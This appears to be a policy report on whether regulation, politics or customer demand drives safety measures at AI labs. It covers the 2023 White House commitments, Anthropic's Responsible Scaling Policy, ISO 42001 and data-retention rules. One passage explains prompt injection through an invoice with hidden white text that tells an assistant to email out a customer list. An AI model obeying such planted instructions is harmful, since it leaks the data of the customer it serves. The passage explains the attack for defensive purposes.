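# How Regulation and Political Pressure Drive Safety Measures at AI Labs

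## How to tell a safety measure taken for governments from one taken for customers

AI safety measures are steps developers take to reduce harm from their models, such as testing a model before release, filtering its output, guarding it against theft, publishing a report on its dangers or limiting who can use it. Most of the measures that attract public attention come from a few companies, called "labs", that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

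Since 2023, governments have pressed AI labs to adopt safety measures. Some asked for public promises and some passed laws. Elsewhere, the pressure came from the prospect of a law or from politicians' anger. Over the same years, the labs gained large business customers, who also want safeguards. When a lab announces a new safeguard, outsiders often cannot tell whether the lab adopted it for governments or for customers.

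Whether a lab adopts a safety measure for governments or for customers affects what protection the public can expect. Customers pay for protection against harm to themselves. A bank that buys access to an AI model wants its own records to stay private, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger grow a dangerous pathogen. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and markets tend to supply too little protection against it. Governments can ask for that protection, but if a lab adopted a measure only because a government wanted it, the lab may weaken or drop it when the government changes.

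### The labs and their safety measures

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large general models. Microsoft and Amazon have their own models and also sell those of rival labs through their cloud services.

In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed senior executives at 100 very large companies and found OpenAI's models in production at 78% of them and Anthropic's at 44%. They disclose that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI. About 81% of the companies were testing or using at least three model families. A buyer in that position can move work to a rival, which gives its requests some weight, although the survey also found that switching is becoming more expensive.

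Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a public inventory that the company updated in July 2026, gives a fair idea of the range of safety measures. Before a release, staff and outside experts attack the model to find its weaknesses (red teaming). Outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run tests. Once a model is in use, smaller programs called classifiers scan prompts and replies for misuse and block some of it. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its model environments, so that one dishonest or careless employee cannot get in alone. It publishes a technical report, or system card, with each new model family. It also sometimes limits a model's release. For example, it gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to partners doing defensive security work and to more than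 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Some of these measures plainly serve the public at large, and others serve the buyer. Many do both, which is where the trouble starts.

### Possible drivers

A driver is a reason without which a company would have adopted a weaker measure or none. It is useful to distinguish six drivers.

Customer demand is the most ordinary. A buyer refuses to sign until the lab offers some protection, or a rival offers it first.

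The influence of binding law is the easiest to document, because companies tend to name the law they are complying with. Anthropic is one of the few companies that openly separate legal requirements from voluntary measures. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and other regulatory requirements. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the rules.

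An expected law can lead a company to act before the law imposes any duty. In its passage on marking AI-generated content, the August edition of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) said that watermarks mostly concern images, which Claude did not produce, and that the company was staying abreast of the technology. By July 2026 Claude still produced text and no images, but the company now wrote that it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines".

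Political standing is what officials with the power to help or hurt a company think of it. Their opinion can have serious consequences. In early 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, the first time it had done so to an American company, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Companies also answer political criticism with safety evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once did so by citing measurements of political neutrality in the system cards of the company's latest models. A lab may also publicise a measure in the hope of shaping the rules. Critics link this to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they bind.

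Fear of lawsuits resembles fear of a law, except that the threat comes from injured people or their families. This fear has mattered most in products that teenagers use.

The last driver is the conviction of the people who work at the labs. Outsiders tend to dismiss it, but they shouldn't entirely, since many founders and researchers worried about dangerous AI before any government did. Still, people can sincerely hold a belief and drop a burdensome policy based on it when nobody else follows. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by Futurism, that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead".

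### The five tests

An investigator can't observe a company's motives directly but can look at five useful signs: the measure's timing, its wording, how widely companies adopted it, whether it lasted after the pressure ended, and whether a paying customer asked for it.

Timing is most useful for ruling out causes. Anthropic first published the RSP in September 2023. Anthropic's inventory now lists the policy under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which came out that October, and under two pledges from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. The code and the pledges came too late to have caused the first version, but they may have influenced later ones.

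Timing is much weaker evidence when a measure comes after the pressure. Companies plan announcements around political events, and a summit gives a lab a date, an audience and a chance to appear with ministers. A policy published the week before a summit may have been ready for months, so that the summit changed only the publication date, or the summit may have forced the lab to finish a slow internal process. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Timing can also make a measure look more voluntary than it was, because a lab that expects a law may act a year early.

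A safety document's wording shows which readers the company had in mind. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control by AI; and harmful manipulation. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. Harmful manipulation appears only in the compliance framework, and it is also a category in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. This is good evidence that Anthropic wrote the framework for regulators, but it doesn't show whether its engineers began testing for manipulation because of the rules or were already doing so.

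One test is to compare which companies adopt a measure. If the labs facing some pressure have adopted it and similar companies without that pressure have not, the pressure probably mattered. If every company has adopted it, including those no government has approached, it has some other cause. This test can mislead because one lab may act under government pressure and the rest may copy it to avoid looking careless, which makes a measure that began with a government look like an industry habit.

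One test is whether a measure lasts after the pressure lifts, which means watching what a company does as well as what it says. In March 2025, after the Biden administration had left office, Anthropic removed from its website the safety promises it had made to the White House in 2023. After the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By August the promises were back in Anthropic's published list. These events don't show whether any test or safeguard changed in the meantime. A measure that lasts was not necessarily voluntary either, since a company may keep a procedure because it has already paid for it or because new pressure has replaced the old.

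The remaining test is whether a customer asked for the measure. Procurement rules, contracts and surveys of buyers can show this, and clear evidence that a customer asked weakens any claim that government was necessary. But a customer may be asking because the law requires it to. European banks are the clearest example. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must write certain terms into their contracts with technology suppliers, including incident notification, inspection rights, the return or deletion of data, and cooperation with regulators. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes a regulators' statement on frontier AI that matters to AI providers because it reinforces what their banking customers must demand, even though it places no new duty on the providers.

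Law and customer demand are separate drivers in principle, but a good deal of the law reaches AI labs as customer demand. In a survey of 851 organisations, KPMG (2026) found that regulatory compliance and cyber risk are now the main forces shaping how companies manage supplier risk.

### What customers ask for

To judge what governments added to labs' safety measures, we need to know what the labs would have to do just to sell their products. There is fairly good evidence on this for 2025 and 2026, most of it about data.

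Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 technology and security professionals in 12 countries in September 2025. Independent privacy certificates play an important role in choosing a vendor, according to 96% of respondents. Only 55% worked for organisations that require contract terms on data ownership and use, so many respondents who value certificates work for organisations that don't require such terms. Sellers do seem to give way when pushed, as 79% reported that their AI providers were willing to adjust contracts or settings to limit how data is used. All the respondents had responsibility for data privacy, and Cisco sells security products, so enthusiasm for privacy protections is probably higher in this survey than among buyers at large.

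The broader surveys give weaker support for the same conclusion. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), of 306 executives, found that organisations put security and integration first when they plan custom AI systems. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, more than a third of large companies preferred closed models, whose makers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly for data security. Wang and colleagues found that surprising, since a company can run an open model entirely on its own machines. Around 80% of those surveyed were comfortable with the labs hosting models for them directly, up from about 40% in March 2024.

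In *AI Vendor Race*, an analysis for Gartner, Lee (2026) found that chief executives of technology companies rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent strategic priorities. Lee advises them to build guardrails because guardrails make buying easier and shorten the sales process. If Lee is right, customers can want a safeguard for some time before vendors notice.

Limits on data retention are the customer demand with the clearest record. When a business sends a prompt to a model, the lab can store the prompt and the reply to help it catch misuse, especially misuse that shows up only across many requests, as when somebody breaks a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces. But this leaves the customer's confidential information on someone else's computers, so business buyers ask for limits. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page promises that the company does not train on an organisation's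 data by default and offers extra controls over retention. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes data-handling terms part of its services agreement. The strictest option is zero data retention, under which the lab keeps no prompts or replies.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering that option, zero retention, for its strongest models as a safety measure. Claude Fable 5 was the first generally available model affected. Anthropic would keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days, then delete them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required otherwise. The rule also applied to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

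Customers objected to Anthropic's data-logging requirement. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a rival system with early customers, which would spot patterns of misuse across related requests without keeping business data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). A day later Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep the data on infrastructure the customer owns (quoted in The Stack, *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*). According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, the new system will arrive in phases from autumn 2026, and until then eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications.

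*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, a trade-press article in CX Today, attributes the change to pushback from enterprise buyers. That is very likely right. The timing alone would also fit a quick response to OpenAI, but the work with 100 customers cannot have started overnight. However, Anthropic says it designed the new system for organisations whose "privacy or regulatory obligations" make retention by Anthropic difficult, so some of those customers were themselves answering to regulators.

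The episode also shows that customer pressure does not always increase safety in the wider sense. Customers wanted less of the 30-day store, which existed to catch people misusing a powerful model against others. Anthropic will find out after it switches over whether monitoring on the customer's own servers works as well.

An audit log records who used a system and what they did, which a company needs when it investigates a leak or is audited. Access controls limit which functions each employee can use. Anthropic offers both to its business customers, along with single sign-on (one company login for everything) and a feature that automatically adds and removes accounts as staff join and leave. Anthropic lists them in its inventory among cybersecurity measures it links to the G7 code and to the Trusted Tech Alliance, another of its voluntary commitments. But it would be hard to argue that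 the G7 is the reason Anthropic offers them, because any large buyer of office software would expect them, whether or not the software contains AI.

Resistance to prompt injection is more specific to AI. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model reads. For example, an invoice processed by a company's AI assistant might contain a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to email the customer list to an outside address. A model that cannot tell the company's instructions from a stranger's may obey. The attack harms the customer using the model, who therefore has a strong reason to want protection, especially as it gives models access to its email and files. Anthropic researches defences, and its classifiers look for such attacks. There is less direct evidence that buyers write this demand into contracts than there is for demands about data, but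 the commercial motive is clear.

A large buyer cannot inspect every supplier, so it asks for proof from an independent auditor. The usual forms are SOC 2, an American accountants' report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which audits cover eight of its business products. A second table covers two government products and includes FedRAMP, the US federal programme for approving cloud services, and its Texan equivalent. These approvals come from governments acting as buyers. OpenAI needs FedRAMP, like SOC 2, because customers will not sign without it.

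### One certificate, five tests

ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI, is relevant to both governments and customers. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An accredited auditor checks the system and issues the certificate, then checks it again every year. The standard leaves much to the company and, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, "does not mandate specific AI controls". A certificate therefore shows that an organisation has a process for dealing with risk, not that any given model is safe.

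Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Its inventory lists the certificate under government-sponsored pledges, but business buyers also ask suppliers for it, so it is unclear whether governments or customers led Anthropic to get it.

Governments and customers both made their requests before Anthropic received its ISO 42001 certificate. The G7 code dates from October 2023 and the Seoul pledges from May 2024. Later in 2024, Microsoft circulated draft data protection rules for its suppliers that covered AI for the first time and referred to ISO 42001. *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024), published that October by the audit firm Schellman, explained the draft to suppliers. Schellman certified Anthropic three months later. Because Microsoft's request came closer to the certification than the governments' requests did, the timing suggests that Anthropic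 sought the certificate for customers, but it doesn't establish this. Audits take time to prepare for, and Anthropic may have started before Microsoft's draft existed.

The announcement's wording slightly favours a business motive. Anthropic (2025) hoped the certificate would reassure "our partners and the public" and mentioned it alongside the company's other voluntary commitments, without naming any law, government or customer. The link to particular pledges comes from the inventory, and it is loose because Anthropic attaches the pledges to a group of nine kinds of risk assessment, only one of which is outside certification. That group carried three pledges in August 2025 and four by July 2026, after Anthropic added the Trusted Tech Alliance, though the certificate itself had not changed. The link is still plausible, because the G7 code encourages companies to adopt international technical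 standards where appropriate.

How widely a measure has spread is more informative. Google Cloud announced the same certificate on 18 December 2024, in a post by its head of risk and compliance (Manfra, 2024). IBM obtained it for its Granite language models, and Oracle for several cloud AI services, with Schellman as auditor. Ontra, a much smaller company that sells software to private investment firms, also obtained it, although no summit had asked it for a pledge. Ontra presents the certificate to buyers alongside SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a promise never to train on their data.

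OpenAI signed the same Seoul commitments as Anthropic in May 2024. In April 2026 its trust portal listed four ISO certificates but not ISO 42001, which appears only on the company's later security page. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had no certificate, but if the Seoul pledge had required one, OpenAI would presumably have mentioned it sooner. So the pledges did not make certification necessary, and a firm that had made no pledge found it worth buying.

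Whether a company keeps a measure after a government changes adds little evidence about whom the measure was for. The Biden administration, which had sponsored the White House promises of 2023, left office a week after Anthropic announced its certificate, and Anthropic kept it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), in a public register that buyers can consult, dates from October 2025. But the G7 code and the Seoul pledges, to which Anthropic had linked the certificate, never lapsed, so that pressure had not ended. An ISO certificate also runs for three years, and a company that dropped one would have to explain why.

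One sign that a lab took a measure for customers is that a paying customer asked for it. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems, explicitly including large language models, to attest each year that it meets Microsoft's data rules and to provide independent proof for the AI section. The supplier can either pay an assessor to certify full compliance with that section or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's status before a deal can go ahead. The certificate is the obvious choice for a supplier with other customers, since an assessment written for Microsoft is of no use to anyone else. Google Cloud also treats ISO 42001 as something customers want, listing it in a table with the certificates that hospitals, card processors and Swiss banks look for.

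Together, the tests suggest that Anthropic sought the certificate for customers. A commercial request came before the certificate, firms outside the pledges bought it, and at least one lab inside the pledges seems to have gone without it for a long time. But Microsoft's 2024 text was a draft, and nothing in the announcement shows that Anthropic had Microsoft in mind. A company that built its reputation on safety might also have wanted to be certified under the first serious AI standard regardless of who was asking.

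### What nobody observes

All of these tests are indirect. Knowing for certain whether a pressure drove a measure would require seeing what the same company would have done in the same month without that pressure, which is impossible.

Surveys of motive do not solve the problem. Cisco's researchers asked organisations about the benefits of AI governance. Achieving corporate values and improving product quality each drew 85%, preparing for regulation 84%, better relations with employees 83%, and the trust of customers, partners and regulators 79%. The answers may be so close because the motives are evenly mixed, or because people agree with any respectable reason a questionnaire offers. Either way, nobody could tell from the scores which reason led organisations to do more than they otherwise would have.

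The idea of a driver is also difficult to apply when either of two pressures would have been enough by itself, which philosophers call overdetermination. If customers alone would have made Anthropic seek its certificate, and the pledges alone would have too, then taking away either one would have changed nothing. By the strict definition neither was a driver, although the company was plainly under pressure from both. Such cases are probably common among the labs, because governments tend to ask first for things that careful companies and careful buyers already partly want.

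To separate the two motives, researchers can look for times when one pressure changes while the others stay roughly constant, such as when an administration leaves office, a bill fails, or a law covers some companies but not their rivals. Anthropic's retention rule came close to such a case, since customers pressed the company and the rule changed within about ten weeks. But OpenAI announced a competing system in the same week, and some of the customers had regulators of their own.

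## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden met with seven AI companies at the White House and announced that they had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. These were public promises to the government, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration that asked for the promises left office eighteen months later, so the commitments are a good place to look for safety measures that depended on a government request.

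The White House began asking companies for safeguards at least two months before the announcement. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safeguards. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This history comes from that day's White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). It was then preparing to release Apple Intelligence, its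 set of AI features, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024).

The administration presented the promises as a stopgap. In September 2023 it called them an "important bridge to government action" and said that it was drafting an executive order and would keep pursuing legislation with both parties. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was planning at least nine expert forums that autumn to prepare for an AI law. The signers were therefore answering a president's request while preparing for a law, so the timing fits either political pressure or regulation as the driver. The executive order followed in October 2023, and the White House later described it as building on the commitments.

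### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain terms, the companies promised to:

1. test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts, in areas that include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments, and set up or join a forum for the purpose;
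3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and dishonest insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance by watermarking;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its proper uses and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
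8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Five of the eight promises, those on testing, weights, flaws, watermarking and reports, covered fewer models than this list suggests. They applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises therefore required no new tests or reports for anything the companies were selling when they signed, and might never require any from a company that stayed a little behind the leaders. The wording also leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023, which would cover nearly every major model since then, or the day of each release, which would cover only models more powerful than any already released.

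In its press summary, the administration left out this limit and promised testing of AI systems "before their release". The restriction appeared in a separate document, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy, drew attention to it within days.

For the companies that signed in September, the White House rewrote the clause to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The older wording would have committed a company like Adobe or Salesforce to almost nothing, since it had little prospect of overtaking GPT-4. But the new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), was weaker elsewhere. A company now had to look for a given danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as privacy law and its contracts allowed.

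The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count, so a signer could argue that a state law such as California's SB 53 has ended its commitments, or that it has not.

The White House also created no way to enforce the promises. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticized this in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and asked Congress for enforceable rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments could be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted before against companies that broke public promises. OpenAI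 reprinted the commitments on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*, which would make it hard for the company to argue that the words were only the government's.

### What they had reason to do anyway

Companies had their own reasons to do much of what they promised. The signers agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and to guard them like their most valuable trade secrets, which a company whose main product is a model already had reason to do. They also agreed that red teaming was "essential for building successful products". A company could keep its promise on flaws by adding its AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already ran, which rewarded people for reporting flaws. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, quoted in FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, said that these were not "game-changing commitments".

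Other items, such as testing for weapons risks and sharing the results with government, mainly protect people who aren't customers. If the commitments changed company behavior, the change should be easiest to see in these items.

### How far the signers kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the commitments. The team, which is not the one that surveyed corporate buyers, broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the text, and marked whether each of the 16 companies had met each one, yes or no.

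The researchers accepted only what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. They searched each company's reports and policies by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%). The whole team then settled the rest.

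OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53%, and no company met every indicator.

The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. These are some of the highest and lowest:

| Indicator | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
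|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-teams for every danger on the list | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

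The indicators that every company met took little effort or were good for business. Wang and colleagues attributed the universal reporting of capabilities to market forces. They credited all 16 companies with joining a forum because all 16 belonged to a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The indicators that almost no company met mostly concern harm to people who aren't customers. This pattern could mean that companies kept the promises that suited them, or that they did the work without disclosing it, since a careful company would rather not discuss insider threats and weapons-related tests.

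Secrecy matters most for model weights, where the scores were worst. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The published paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right because, with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.

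A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. The companies had promised in the sixth commitment to publish reports on their models, but they had not promised to publish anything about their defences. A lab that described its defences in detail would help thieves, and it might also lack the authority to reveal what it had shared with a government. Some of the signers do little model development, so they had few weights to guard.

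Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had publicly met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could presumably disclose more without endangering themselves. This is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show whether the silent ones protect their weights well.

In other cases, the researchers scored companies generously. Companies that did not generate sound or images received the watermarking points without doing anything. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Small gaps between companies' scores deserve little weight, since Wang and colleagues put Microsoft at 83%, level with OpenAI, in a longer preprint.

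None of this measures what the commitments changed, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024. They had no scores from early 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed, such as xAI, which the White House never listed as a signer. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the early group had slightly longer to publish its documents, but they suspect that its business practices suited the commitments better from the start. That seems likely, because the White House first negotiated with companies that were building frontier models, and the resulting commitments consist of things such companies can do.

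The measure most likely to have needed government was OpenAI and Anthropic giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing. No customer had an obvious reason to ask for this, and the institute existed only because the government created it. Even so, the companies may have given access more because the institute asked for it than because of a promise made in 2023.

### Measures that companies tied to the commitments

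Several signers published accounts of how they were keeping their promises. Google did so in 2023, and Salesforce followed in autumn 2024, reporting better red teaming and less toxic output from one of its features. FedScoop took such updates as some evidence that the commitments had pushed companies to be open about their progress, but noted that it was unclear whether they had done the work only because of the pledge. Meta and Microsoft prepared their accounts for Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, so another government also influenced the timing.

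These accounts are weak evidence about the measures. A company reporting on a promise will naturally list everything that fits it, including work it had planned anyway. Wang and colleagues also found some of the claims unjustified. Meta counted its published documents on its models as information sharing, which the researchers thought should mean more than publishing. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

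Bug bounties show whether companies kept their promises better than the protection of model weights does. Companies want outsiders to know that they pay for reports, so they have little reason to hide a bounty. The average score for the commitment on reporting flaws was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero, which looks more like inaction than secrecy. This isn't conclusive, since some bounties are open only to invited researchers. Anthropic (2024) described two private programmes, one for security flaws and one for safety flaws in its models. It linked them to the G7 code and did not mention the White House.

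Of everything that followed the commitments, the Frontier Model Forum matches them most closely. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit days after the July announcement to work on safety research and standards. The second commitment had called on signers to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards, so the timing and wording suggest a connection. But companies rarely set up an industry body in a few days. The four founders were the companies whose chief executives had met Biden in May, and they may have been planning the Forum while officials were drafting the text. In that case, the officials may have written the clause with the Forum in mind.

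Companies could sign the commitments without joining the Forum. Amazon and Meta made the same promise in July 2023 but did not join until May 2024, and Inflection was still not a member at the end of that year. The six members averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum's technical reports partly explain how to meet voluntary commitments. But the six were also the largest developers of frontier models among the signers, and would probably have scored highest anyway.

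The Forum outlasted the administration, so its members evidently have their own uses for it. In 2026 it announced plans to extend its information sharing to organisations outside its membership, according to Anthropic.

### After the administration changed

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signers whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said that they would, and Nvidia said that its position had not changed. OpenAI's spokesperson talked about working with the new administration as the company had with the old one. Amazon and Salesforce replied in general terms about safeguards, and IBM argued against mandatory outside audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

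These answers bear almost no relation to the scores, which reflect published evidence. Inflection and Scale AI each scored 37% and Nvidia 50%, while the two companies that declined to comment scored 80% and 73%.

Experts disagreed about what would follow. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected federal pressure to ease and safety to become a lower priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order, but the commitments were the companies' own, and the government did not ask for them to be withdrawn.

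Anthropic is the easiest signer to track through the change, because its public inventory links safety measures to promises. MLex reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the inventory's commitments page opened with 72 promises made over 16 months. Anthropic took the White House commitments off its website in March 2025, said it still intended to honour them, and had restored them by August.

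People of Color in Tech presented the removal as a retreat from promises on bias and discrimination, which the first and seventh commitments both cover. Anthropic's pages give no sign that the work stopped. Its August 2025 and July 2026 editions both still described research on discriminatory model outputs, and the later one had added political even-handedness to the same list of subjects. These are the company's own descriptions, though, and they don't show how much work it did.

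An archived copy of Anthropic's page lists the White House commitments of July 2023 fourth among eight pledges but links no specific measures to them. The copy is dated November 2024 but mentions a project that began in February 2025. It links Anthropic's safety tests, bug bounties, security controls and public reports to other promises, chiefly the G7 code and the Seoul pledges. It also links measures to a later White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery. In July 2026, the page still linked none to the 2023 commitments.

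Anthropic most likely stopped citing the White House commitments because it had signed newer ones with the same content. It wrote that its various promises had "considerable overlap in their core requirements". The removal is therefore a poor test of what the White House had caused. External red teaming, bug bounties and two-person control over access to models appear in both the archived copy and the July 2026 edition, but throughout that time Anthropic also had commitments to the G7 and to the governments that had met in Seoul.

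## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

On 19 September 2023, two months after the White House announced its commitments, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop developing and releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. No government required this promise, and it was stricter than the White House commitments, which covered tests, reports and security but named no circumstances in which a company had to stop. Customers had little reason to ask for such a rule either, since businesses that build on a model usually want the next version on time. Only Anthropic's own staff and the embarrassment of breaking a public promise could hold the company to the policy.

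### How the 2023 policy worked

The RSP was the first published safety framework, meaning a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The policy set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. One was the ability to significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. Each threshold triggered a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic tested its models to see how close they were to the thresholds. The first version of the policy required tests every three months, with a margin so that a model would not pass a threshold between rounds.

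The weapons threshold triggered ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) still lists its October 2024 plans for that level on its page of RSP updates. To prevent misuse, classifiers would scan prompts and replies in real time, slower programs would check for anything the classifiers missed, and staff would quickly fix any jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. To prevent theft, several people would have to approve access to the model weights, and security staff would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

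Anthropic would have to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the RSP "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate protection was in place.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened in October 2024. Under the 2023 policy, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then have to press the US government to act.

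### What the policy was for

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, joined full time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When version 3.0 came out in February 2026, he published a long personal account of what the policies were meant to do and how well they had worked.

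Karnofsky wanted the policies to force companies to work on safeguards. A company that has publicly said it is unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. He also wanted to create practices that regulation could adopt. If politicians wanted strict rules, they could treat the companies' own policies as a minimum, and if they didn't, the policies might be the best protection available. Finally, he wanted to build agreement about the risks by getting companies to link their tests to specific dangers.

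The RSP is an example of regulatory positioning because Anthropic wanted to supply regulators with practices. Regulatory positioning means adopting or publicising a measure to influence rules or a company's standing with the people who make them. The motive can be public-spirited, as when a lab that wants strict rules shows that they are workable, or self-serving, as when a lab that fears strict rules offers lawmakers its existing practices instead.

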